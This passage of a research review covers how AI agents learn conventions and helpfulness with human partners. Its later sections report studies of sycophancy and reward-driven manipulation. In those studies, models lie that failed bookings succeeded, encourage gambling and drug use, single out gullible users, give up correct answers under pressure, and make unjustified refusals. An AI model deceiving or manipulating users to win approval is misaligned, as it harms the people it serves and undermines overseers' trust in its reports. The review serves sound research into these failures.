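2. They trained an agent as a best response to that model, with a small penalty for unusual actions.
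3. During play, the agent searched ahead but stayed close to its trained policy, mainly to avoid disasters in unfamiliar situations.

Unlike the challenge, this study tested its agents with people. Fifty-six players of mixed ability each played one game with the new agent, one with an ordinary best response to a clone, and one with a human expert, without knowing which partner was which. They averaged 17.2 with the new agent, 16.7 with the ordinary best response and 14.5 with the experts. The difference between the two agents was well within the margin of error. The ordinary best response had scored 23.2 with the clone it trained with, so its score with a simulated partner greatly overestimated how well it would do with people.

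How well a convention works depends on who shares it. Human experts averaged 23.1 with other experts but 9.1 with beginners. Both agents averaged between 14 and 15 with beginners, but with experts they did worse than human experts did. The researchers think this is partly because the expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, while the agents learned from a broader public.

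In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with the two agents. The new agent averaged 22.2 points and the ordinary best response 21.2, and 32% of the new agent's games were perfect, compared with 23% of the ordinary best response's. Neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.097 and *p* = 0.058). These results are encouraging but fairly weak evidence that human regularisation improves on training with a clone. Neither experiment included a plain clone.

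The bridge study relied on a fixed cloned partner, rather than a penalty, to keep its agent close to the original clone. Lockhart and colleagues adjusted each bid's probability by the exponential of its estimated value, much as piKL does, but they started each round of training from the improved agent, so it could have drifted far from the clone. It stayed close because any bid the partner would misread led to a poor contract and a low estimated value.

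The researchers tested the agent with one human expert, a co-author of the paper. Over 32 deals, the expert scored 0.97 points per deal more with the agent as a partner than with WBridge5, but the standard error was 0.76, so the difference could easily be due to chance. More usefully, the expert commented that the agent kept to the same bidding system as WBridge5 and differed from it only in judgement.

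Bridge was also an easier case for imitation. A single program using one bidding system had produced all the training data, and the clone predicted 93.9% of its bids, while the BoardGameArena clone predicted 64% of people's moves. Lockhart and colleagues say their method needs recordings in which everyone uses the same conventions, so it would not apply directly to a group with mixed conventions.

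An agent can also respect a convention without using it exactly as people do. In *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, Kantack (2021) built a Hanabi agent that rated possible moves with 12 adjustable weights. He fitted the weights to 376 of his own decisions, producing a clone that matched his decisions 64% of the time. He then adjusted the weights to make a second agent that scored well with the clone.

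People often use a hint to single out one playable card, but they sometimes single out unplayable ones too. The second agent had a heavy penalty for singling out unplayable cards, while the clone had none. The agent also put less weight than the clone on playing a card that its partner had singled out. It therefore copied human habits imperfectly in both roles, being stricter when giving hints and more cautious when receiving them.

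With 21 people it had not played with before, Kantack's agent averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than an agent he calls SAD "off-belief". That seems to conflict with the challenge, in which Off-Belief Learning beat the best response to a clone. But Kantack's label combines the names of two methods, so it is unclear how similar that agent is to the one in the challenge. Kantack had also written the singling-out convention into his own agent's 12 features, which helps explain why so few decisions were enough.

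In simpler tasks, a few examples can be enough without any such design. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) builds on a method by Lerer and Peysakhovich that combines self-play with a few recorded examples. Through self-play, agents can learn that everyone must drive on the same side, and the examples then only have to show which side. The paper adds a discriminator that compares the agent's actions with a larger set of recorded actions, which don't have to include what prompted them. With as few as two full examples, the resulting agents came closer to the existing convention than agents trained with earlier methods.

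They adopted the conventions of artificial agents, in tasks with far fewer workable conventions than Hanabi. In the Hanabi challenge, combining self-play with 1,858 human games raised the score only from 10.16 to 12.76.

### Building a convention with one partner

All these agents adopted conventions during training. To form a new one, an agent has to change how it acts as it gets to know a partner. According to Fukushima and Puphal, Shih and colleagues showed in 2021 that dividing a policy into two parts can help, with one part for the task and one for the conventions shared with a particular partner. The same partners can then reuse the second part in a different task. For example, two people who have learned to pass each other on the left in one corridor don't need to relearn this in the next.

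Researchers usually study new conventions with repeated reference games. A speaker and a listener see the same set of pictures, and the speaker describes one for the listener to pick out. Both then learn whether the choice was right, and the same pictures come up again in later rounds. Experiments since the 1960s have found that people's descriptions get shorter and listeners become more accurate. Speakers mostly drop words and rarely introduce new ones, so each pair settles on its own short names.

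Hua and Artzi tested language models that can process images on this task in 2024. The models were nearly as good as people as listeners, but as speakers they kept giving long descriptions. Prompting did not fix this satisfactorily. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025), Hua, Wang and Artzi found the same problem in a text version of the task, where the speaker had to describe everyday objects without naming them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two smaller open models all failed to shorten their messages and often made them longer. These models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones. Vaduguru and colleagues mention that RLHF tends to make responses longer, which is one possible cause.

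Hua and colleagues taught the habit by imitation. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mentioned more than once, such as an object that gets a long description at first and a short one later. For later mentions, they trained the model to prefer the character's short phrase over the earlier long one. For first mentions, they trained it to prefer the long phrase, so that it would not abbreviate before its partner knew what the short phrase meant. They also taught it to put a special marker before repeated mentions. The training used about 21,000 pairs of phrases, none of them from reference games.

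After training, the open model Gemma shortened its messages by 26% over six rounds, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama shortened its by 14%. Both also became more consistent in their wording, and their listener, another language model, became more accurate. So an agent can learn from recordings the general habit of forming conventions, even though the recordings don't contain the particular conventions it will need. People still did considerably better, getting down to 17 characters. That figure excludes about a third of the human speakers, who kept changing their descriptions, some because they had misunderstood the instructions.

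Vaduguru and colleagues taught the habit by having a speaker model and a listener model play simulated games with four images each. At every turn, the speaker produced four descriptions and the listener guessed an image from each one. The researchers trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description the listener had understood over any that was longer or had failed. They then tested the speaker with human listeners, who played 126 games with photographs and 120 with tangrams, which are abstract shapes made of geometric pieces. These totals include comparison games with other speakers.

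With photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter over a game, and listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth time a photograph came up, people responded to the trained speaker 52% faster than to a speaker that did not adapt.

A speaker rewarded only for being understood was more accurate, but its messages grew 7% longer over a game. A speaker rewarded only for brevity wrote messages so unclear that a simulated listener did little better than guess. People have a reason to be brief because talking takes effort, but a language model has one only if its training provides it. Hua and colleagues note that their own method teaches a model to reproduce people's economical language without weighing costs and benefits itself.

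The two studies used different games, models and listeners, so the larger reduction in the second doesn't show that reward works better than imitation. The second method also relied on human language, since both models were first trained on large amounts of human text and the listener was then trained on descriptions written by people. This probably helps explain why human listeners could understand the short names the speaker came up with.

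Shortening messages is also only part of forming a convention. A speaker could cut a few words every round, whether or not the listener was following, and still score well on average. A better test would be what the speaker does when a short name fails. People sometimes go back to a fuller description when a listener seems confused. Hua and colleagues leave that ability to future work.

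## Helpfulness: copied helpers and helpers trained on the outcome

In Overcooked and Hanabi, both players know the goal. A helper often has to infer its partner's goal, and a wrong guess makes extra work for both. Researchers have used copying and reward to train agents to handle this uncertainty, first in virtual worlds and more recently with language models.

### Helping to build a hidden house

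Laidlaw and colleagues made the goal in their Minecraft task hard to guess. The plot is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. That allows about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier experiments of this kind had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant practised on one set of houses and was tested on another. It needs to know little about the house for some tasks, such as digging a foundation the player has marked out, but has to infer details for others, such as adding the final decorations.

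The standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned to build almost nothing had to work out what the house looked like and decide what to do about it at the same time. It learned both from a single noisy score that also depended on the builder's moves. The best of many adjusted versions built about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero, the algorithm that gives the paper its name, learns the two skills separately. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search relies on knowing what each move leads to and who has won. The Minecraft assistant knows neither what the builder will do next nor which blocks belong in the house, so its network has to predict both. From the history *h* of the session so far, it estimates:

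- p(θ | *h*), the probability of each kind of block in each cell of the hidden house θ;
- p(*b* | *h*), the probability of each move *b* the builder might make next;
- which of its own moves look promising;
- how much reward is still to come.

The search tries a move *a*, draws a builder's move *b* from the second prediction, and values the result at

Σ_θ *R*(*s*, *b*, *a*; θ) · p(θ | *h*′),

where *R* is the shared reward, *s* is the current state of the plot and *h*′ is the history with the new moves added. Suppose the network thinks there is a 70% chance that a certain cell should hold stone. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40% it would be worth −0.2, and the assistant would do better to wait until the builder's moves tell it more.

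After each batch of practice with the simulated builder, the network learns to predict the houses and the builder's moves more accurately, and to choose the moves that the search favoured. Much of this is ordinary supervised learning, as in cloning, but the network predicts the builder and the house instead of copying a helper. A version without memory contributed nothing to the house. The search was needed only for training. The finished assistant built as much with the search switched off, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during play.

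The choice of simulated builder also affected how much the assistants helped. The researchers trained one assistant with each of eight builders and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL builders, which combine a clone with planning, helped most, and those trained with purely reward-driven builders helped least.

### How the copying and interactive assistants compared

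The researchers compared an AssistanceZero assistant with the copying assistant, first with a piKL builder and then with 16 people. The first two columns of results come from the simulated builder, and the ratings, out of 5, come from the people:

| Assistant | Blocks the builder placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Copying | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
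| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The copying assistant saved the simulated builder almost no work, while the AssistanceZero assistant saved it about a quarter of its work. In a test with sixteen people, participants needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than when they built alone. They didn't know which assistant they had, and the researchers balanced the order of the conditions because people get faster with practice. The sample was small, but the margins of error for the two AI assistants' ratings didn't overlap.

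Participants were especially impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant responded to corrections. In one example, it built the walls too tall, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. Nobody had rewarded it for obeying corrections. The broken block probably made the whole top row look less likely to belong in the house, so removing the rest became worth points. A clone could learn this only from recordings of a human helper who made such mistakes and then fixed them.

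The copying assistant learned from only nine sessions of help. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings, so careless tuning probably doesn't explain its poor results, but tuning can't supply situations that the recordings lack. DeepMind's Playhouse clone, which had far more data, followed instructions well and asked clarifying questions, so the Minecraft result doesn't show that copied helpers are generally useless.

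Like AssistanceZero, the standard algorithm practised with a simulated builder and learned from reward, but it built little more than the copying assistant did. Much of AssistanceZero's success therefore came from predicting the house separately and planning with that prediction. The study did not test a copying assistant with a similar goal predictor, which would have helped to separate the effect of the learning signal from that of the network's design.

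The 26% figure was also measured with the same simulated builder that the assistant had trained with, which gave it an advantage over the copying assistant. The trial with people is therefore stronger evidence. It also suggests that practice with a model based on just five people can prepare an assistant to work with other people.

The study has no RLHF baseline, so it doesn't show how AssistanceZero would compare with the usual training method for chat assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF's comparisons of single responses would be hard to make in Minecraft. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a judge can hardly say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The assistant also couldn't speak, so the experiment tested help based on watching someone, without asking questions.

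### Improving a clone with feedback in the Playhouse

An earlier DeepMind study, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), did add feedback to a clone, and used much more human data. The study began with an agent that copied people in the Playhouse. People then gave this clone instructions. In some sessions, a second person watched and took over when the clone failed, which produced recordings of how to recover from its mistakes.

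Raters watched videos of these sessions, and of sessions between two people, and marked the moments when the player following instructions made progress or went wrong. They made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 sessions. Because two open-ended sessions may have nothing in common, the team compared moments within the same session.

A reward model learned to give a score *U* to everything that had happened up to a given moment. If there were only positive marks between an earlier time *t* and a later time *t*′, training minimised

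−ln σ(*U*(*t*′) − *U*(*t*)),

where σ is the S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. This pushes the later score above the earlier one. If there were only negative marks, the two scores changed places in the formula. The agent's reward at each step was the change in *U*, so picking up the right toy earned reward and picking up the wrong one lost it.

For practice, the team recreated the room from a recorded session and replayed the instruction-giver's words and movements while the agent acted freely. This didn't require a live person, but the replayed instruction-giver couldn't answer questions. The raters' guidelines counted relevant questions as progress, such as asking which of two balls to put in a box. The reward model could therefore give higher scores for asking, but the agent couldn't practise using the reply.

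The team also trained an agent by having it interact live with a clone of the instruction-givers. People found the resulting agent about as successful as the one trained with replays. It did worse on recorded scenarios in which people had tried to challenge the agent, but equally well on easier ones.

The agent trained with replays kept copying people during its reward training. In live five-minute sessions, the people giving instructions judged it successful 89% of the time, or 93% of the rate for human players. The plain clone did significantly worse. It had the same design as DeepMind's 2021 agent, which succeeded over 70% of the time in an earlier round of tests. In a scripted test of putting one object next to another, the rewarded agent succeeded about twice as often as the clone. The clone had already stopped improving on that test, so training it for longer would not have closed the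 gap. The rewarded agent also did better than a clone more than twice its size.

The comparison is more informative about copying than the Minecraft one, because the clone here was good and both agents had the same starting point. But the rewarded agent also benefited from millions of judgements that the clone never received, so its advantage could come from that extra information as well as from the practice.

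The source of the reward also mattered. Another agent, rewarded by the programs that marked the scripted tests, did well on those tests, but raters scored it poorly in scenarios taken from real sessions. This supports the DeepMind team's earlier warning about rewarding agents by scripted rules.

The team repeated the cycle for one task, building towers. People played 55,000 sessions with the clone and then 66,000 with the improved agent, and each round of new marks produced a better agent. After the second round, the agent scored higher than human players on a tower-building test. This is fairly close to learning from live partners, although the marks still came from people watching videos.

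The gains were larger for moving objects than for answering questions. Abramson and colleagues also warn that judging moments one at a time could make an agent short-sighted. For example, tidying a shelf may require taking everything off it first. If raters often mark that step as a mistake, the agent may learn to avoid it.

### Assistants that practise with simulated users

Language models made it easier to give an assistant in training a partner that can answer its questions. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate users who wanted help with a document, a piece of code or a maths problem. Only the simulated user knew the goal. The researchers wanted to correct assistants' habit of answering at once instead of asking what the user wants, which they attribute to RLHF.

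The reward for a reply *m* depends on how the rest of the conversation goes. If *h* is the conversation so far, *g* is the user's goal and *f* is a possible continuation, the reward is

E_f[*R*(*h*, *m*, *f* | *g*)].

The reward *R* is the sum of a score for the finished work and an AI judge's score for how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. The simulation covers only the next few turns to limit computation. Asking a question adds nothing to the score for the finished work at that point, but it can lead to a high reward if the answer results in a better document in fewer words.

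The team trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. One version copied the replies that had earned the highest rewards in simulated conversations. Another practised with the simulated user and learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to favour better replies over worse ones. The results with simulated users were:

| Version | Document's similarity to the target | Code that worked | Correct maths answers | Interactivity when writing documents |
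|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| Copied the best replies | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68 |
| Practised, with DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

The version trained by copying did slightly better than a prompt on the tasks themselves, and practice improved the results further. The copied replies came from a model, so this doesn't test copying people. The version that practised had also received more training in total. A cleaner comparison changed only how far ahead the reward was measured. On the document task, rewards that included the simulated future produced better documents, shorter conversations and more interactivity than rewards for the immediate reply.

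The prompted model sometimes asked for clarification when it didn't need any, which interrupted the conversation. Training on the outcome somewhat discourages such questions, because they add length without improving the result.

In a trial with real users, 201 people wrote documents with the help of an anonymous assistant. Compared with models without this training, CollabLLM raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Participants described the other models as passively agreeing, and said CollabLLM asked useful questions and made suggestions. This is good evidence that practising with a simulated user can change how an assistant helps real ones, though the trial did not include an assistant trained to copy a skilled human collaborator.

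Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a similar simulated user, a role-playing language model, and found that this gave it no measurable advantage with people. Training with a simulated user that had learned from real messages did give it an advantage. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results. Wu and colleagues scored the finished work against a reference and penalised length, while Suh and colleagues relied entirely on AI judges and trained a smaller assistant. Suh and colleagues' 283 participants also saw two replies side by side at every turn and picked one. People choosing this way can easily prefer a finished draft to a clarifying question, even if the question would have led to a better draft later.

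In direct comparisons, people preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user to the one trained with the role-player 57% of the time. They often described it as more personal and more aware of context, but liked it less when they wanted something short. On a benchmark built from real conversations and scored by AI judges, its advantage was largest in creative writing, role play and editing, and the two assistants did not differ significantly in maths or coding. Training with the realistic user seems to have improved how the assistant worked with people more than its ability to solve problems.

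When the simulated users were swapped, the score of the assistant trained with the role-player fell from 88.5 out of 100 to 72.9 with the user trained on real messages. The assistant trained with that realistic user scored 82.5 with it and 88.7 with the unfamiliar role-player. In a related comparison, the gap with the realistic user widened as conversations went on.

The role-player trained an assistant that did better on the benchmark when it started from a real person's first message, and giving it varied personalities helped slightly more. These changes did not close the gap, and neither did building the role-player on a larger and more capable model. But a larger version of the realistic user did produce a better assistant. Using a stronger model to play the user seems to help only if that model has learned from real users.

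Simulated users also tend to give in too easily, so an assistant that practises with them could learn that pressure works. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested simulated users against agents that used tricks such as false urgency to make them accept a bad deal. Some models gave in much less when they reasoned before replying, and the researchers trained a simulated user to do this while keeping track of its own goals.

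### When asking becomes a habit

Practice with simulated users can also make a model ask too many questions. The AI company Reflection found this while training Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the training included tasks in which Beam used software tools on behalf of a simulated customer or employer. Some simulated users held back details until the model asked for them. Conversations with simulated users averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls.

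The model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The company responded with one penalty for superfluous material, such as needless follow-up questions, and another for unjustified refusals and for asking for clarification when the model should have answered. Both kinds of question became less common, although the report doesn't say by how much.

This looks more like a social disposition than a higher score on the training tasks does, because the model's tendency to ask questions carried over to new situations. Asking had been worthwhile with the simulated users, but the model also did it unhelpfully with people who had already told it everything it needed. Reward may not have been the only cause, since the company also trained the model to copy examples of similar conversations.

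### Learning from conversations that have already happened

Developers can avoid simulated users by training models on existing conversations with real users. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, studied WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of messages, users gave some feedback while trying to get a better answer, for example by asking for more detail. Only about 1% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction. Users therefore reveal a lot about what they want, but mostly by complaining or refining their requests.

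The researchers turned these messages into training data in two ways. In the first, a model rewrote an unsatisfactory reply using the user's next message, and training taught it to prefer the rewrite. In the second, the model wrote 64 replies to the same request. A reward model then picked the best and worst in the light of a summary of that user's past preferences. Both methods used DPO, which maximises the average of

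ln σ(β[ln(π(*y*⁺) / π₀(*y*⁺)) − ln(π(*y*⁻) / π₀(*y*⁻))]),

where *y*⁺ is the better reply, *y*⁻ is the worse one, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original model and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The probabilities all depend on the conversation and on the summary of the user. The formula rewards the model for making *y*⁺ more probable and *y*⁻ less so. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data only copies *y*⁺, and it gave worse results with both methods. The comparison suggests that an assistant benefits from learning what to avoid, although in this case too the copied replies came from a model.

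OpenAI's o3 model compared each assistant's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained model won 32.5% of the comparisons. Training it on rewrites made without the user's feedback raised this to 46.3%, and including the feedback raised it to 52.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the feedback. Feedback made a bigger difference to personalisation. When the assistants also received a summary of the user's preferences, o3 judged that replies from the one trained with feedback suited the user better than ChatGPT's in 62.5% of comparisons, against 54.6% for the one trained without it.

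Training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on a similar amount of data from 10, just as agents in Overcooked benefited from varied partners. Many messages were unhelpful or inconsistent, though, and the method with rewrites improved the overall result by about 23 points with a quality filter but only 2.5 points without it.

Ten people also judged 50 replies each and preferred the two trained assistants to the original model 73% and 74% of the time. However, they were judging other people's conversations, so they had to guess what the real user would have liked. In the training data, Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from Llama but kept the users' messages, so a complaint about a ChatGPT reply may not have fitted the Llama reply that replaced it. The researchers expect a bigger improvement from an assistant that keeps learning from its own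 users.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use the follow-up message without a rewrite or a separate reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model says yes and then adds a sentence of explanation, and the user complains. If the model had seen the complaint beforehand, it would have been less likely to add the explanation. The method measures this change for each word *w* as

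ln[π(*w* | *h*, *o*) / π(*w* | *h*)],

where *h* is everything before that word and *o* is the user's next message. If seeing the complaint lowers a word's probability from 0.6 to 0.1, the value is about −1.8, and training makes the word less likely next time. When the next message is about something else, the values are close to zero and the model hardly changes.

The researchers applied this to 14,000 WildChat conversations in which users had often expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. The gains on standard tests were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a comparison of general helpfulness and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on the helpfulness comparison, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but became slightly worse at hard maths and coding problems. Using a random sample of conversations also produced some improvement,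 but less.

Training Qwen3-4B to copy the assistant's replies in the same conversations cut its score on the first test from 37.9% to 18.9% and its score for following instructions from 81.9% to 73.2%. But some of those replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model that does worse on many of these tests, and users had shown some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The result is a reason not to copy every reply in a log, but it is little evidence about the effects of copying good human helpers.

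In this study, a model learned to suit a user who liked short, casual and simple answers. After only 50 exchanges, its replies beat the original model's over 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model's style reversed too. But the user was another language model, which also judged the replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that real users could steer such a model towards misleading or unsafe answers, since the method doesn't distinguish useful corrections from demands for sycophancy.

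## When people's approval is the reward: pleasing, influencing and helping

On a fourth view, acting with people does change an agent's social habits, but towards whatever the partner rewards, which may not be help. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that training an agent to maximise a reward gives it an incentive to influence the source of that reward by any means it can find. When the reward is a person's approval, the agent can earn it by solving the person's problem, but also by flattering them, hiding bad news or talking them into wanting something easier.

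Researchers have mostly studied this as sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The concern also applies to methods that learn from users' messages without ratings. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises whatever the user in the conversation values.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

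Suppose a user mentions a false belief, and a model can agree with it or correct it. Before reward training, the model agrees 20% of the time. Raters who compare the two replies prefer the agreeable one 60% of the time. A standard reward model then scores the agreeable reply higher by the log-odds of that preference, which is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens next. Training usually maximises the reward with a penalty for straying from the original policy π₀. In the ideal case it ends at a policy of the same form as piKL's:

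π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp[β*r*(*x*, *y*)],

where *x* is the conversation, *y* is the reply, *r* is the learned reward and β is the optimisation pressure, which rises as the penalty gets weaker. In this example, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5:

| Optimisation pressure β | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that agree with the false belief | 20% | 27% | 36% | 65% | 94% |

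A model that copied the raters' choices would agree 60% of the time. Training on reward can push the rate higher, because it keeps favouring the higher-scoring reply. If raters preferred the agreeable reply only 40% of the time, the model would agree in just 3% of cases at β = 5. The result also depends on the model's initial rate of agreement, which is set by copying, because training on reward multiplies the initial odds. A model that began by agreeing once in a thousand times would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 5, even with raters who prefer agreement.

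The result is more worrying if the model can tell users apart. Suppose a tenth of users prefer the agreeable reply 90% of the time, and the rest prefer it 20% of the time. At β = 2, the model would agree with the first group 95% of the time and with the others about 1.5% of the time. Its overall rate would fall from 20% to 11%, so a test that averaged over users would show an improvement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then generated several replies to a question and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number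 of replies on those questions and fell on the others.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that this bias toward agreement is strongest when users rate their own conversations, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button.

### Learning which users to please

Williams and colleagues studied training on users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model to favour the thumbs-up kind.

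In one task, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and they could not see the error. They tended to give low ratings when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another task, users wanted to gamble, steal or take drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them, sometimes with practical advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

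Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the second task with a mixed population. Notes about each user described some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent, and only the first group rewarded harmful replies. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. It also learned to identify susceptible users by their favourite colour when they made up half the population and nothing else distinguished them from the rest.

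In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, so the model had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It made more mistakes, but still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the other group. The model adapted to its partner, much as the Overcooked agents did, but used that adaptation to exploit people.

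The habits carried over to new topics and often to other tasks, but standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed them. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same on these tests as the original.

Adding safety examples, even until they made up 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful encouragement but made the model look better on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, this stopped the model from lying about bookings but left it steering users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Reading the model's reasoning might not expose the problem either. When the researchers had a trained model reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

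All the users in the study were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. The study therefore can't show how common such users are among real people, only that a fairly simple training method can find them when they are rare.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT, a widely used product, has had a similar problem. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

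The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that users' ratings can favour more agreeable replies. The chatbot's memory of past conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's other test results generally looked good, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' approval and later called this the wrong decision.

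OpenAI's account fits the mechanism, but it is an early assessment of several changes made at once. OpenAI did not report results with only the ratings removed, so we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed.

### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Comparing versions of the same model at different stages of training gives better evidence about the cause. Early results conflicted. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large models already tended to agree with users' opinions before any training as assistants, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Many researchers then came to see preference training as the main source of sycophancy.

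*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the disagreement by separating two kinds of behaviour. The study tested 13 versions of open models from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" appeared before the question. In the other, the user objected after the model had answered.

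For the first test, the researchers measured how firmly the model held its answer by

ln *p*(own answer) − ln *p*(suggested answer).

A suggestion reduces the lead that a model's own answer has over the suggested one, and the model changes its answer only if the lead disappears. If a suggestion reduces the lead by 2 points, a model with a lead of 1 can change its answer, while a model with a lead of 5 will not, even though the suggestion influenced both equally. Training models as assistants made them hold their answers much more firmly, so they changed them less often. This could look like less sycophancy, but the models did not give the suggestions less weight.

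Models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to such claims, and a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. Later training mostly kept this ranking. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two suggestions, the one that had more influence on the original model also had more influence on the finished version. This kind of deference therefore comes from imitating text. It is not always a fault, since a professor's opinion is usually some evidence.

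Giving in to an objection was different. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three original models that the researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers. The finished models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly. The Tülu-3 family gave in most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training, while the OLMo-2 family gave in more after each stage. So copying example responses can teach a model to back down, and preference training can strengthen or weaken that habit.

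These were fairly small models that answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. A larger model that reasoned before answering might respond differently.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied preference training in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training with DPO.

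The training data contained almost no conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gave in. It also didn't record users' approval. In about half the pairs, the preferred reply was the one from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the other came from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in when challenged. Training with DPO apparently passed this tendency on, even though the replies looked neutral.

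A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies became the preferred ones, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate.

The researchers also trained the model to copy the preferred replies from the full dataset. This raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. As in the worked example, comparing better and worse replies had a larger effect than copying. No user, live or simulated, took part in this training, so a model can become more sycophantic without interaction or a taste for flattery.

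### Influence learned from recordings

Hong and colleagues showed that an agent can also learn to influence people without interacting with anyone during training. They applied offline reinforcement learning to recordings of people playing Overcooked and tested the resulting agents with 10 people who had not been part of the training. In one version of the game, a soup was worth double if the human partner delivered it. The agent got people to deliver soups by leaving a plate beside them, a strategy it had combined from parts of separate games. It scored higher than agents trained to imitate either the same recordings or only the 10 best games.

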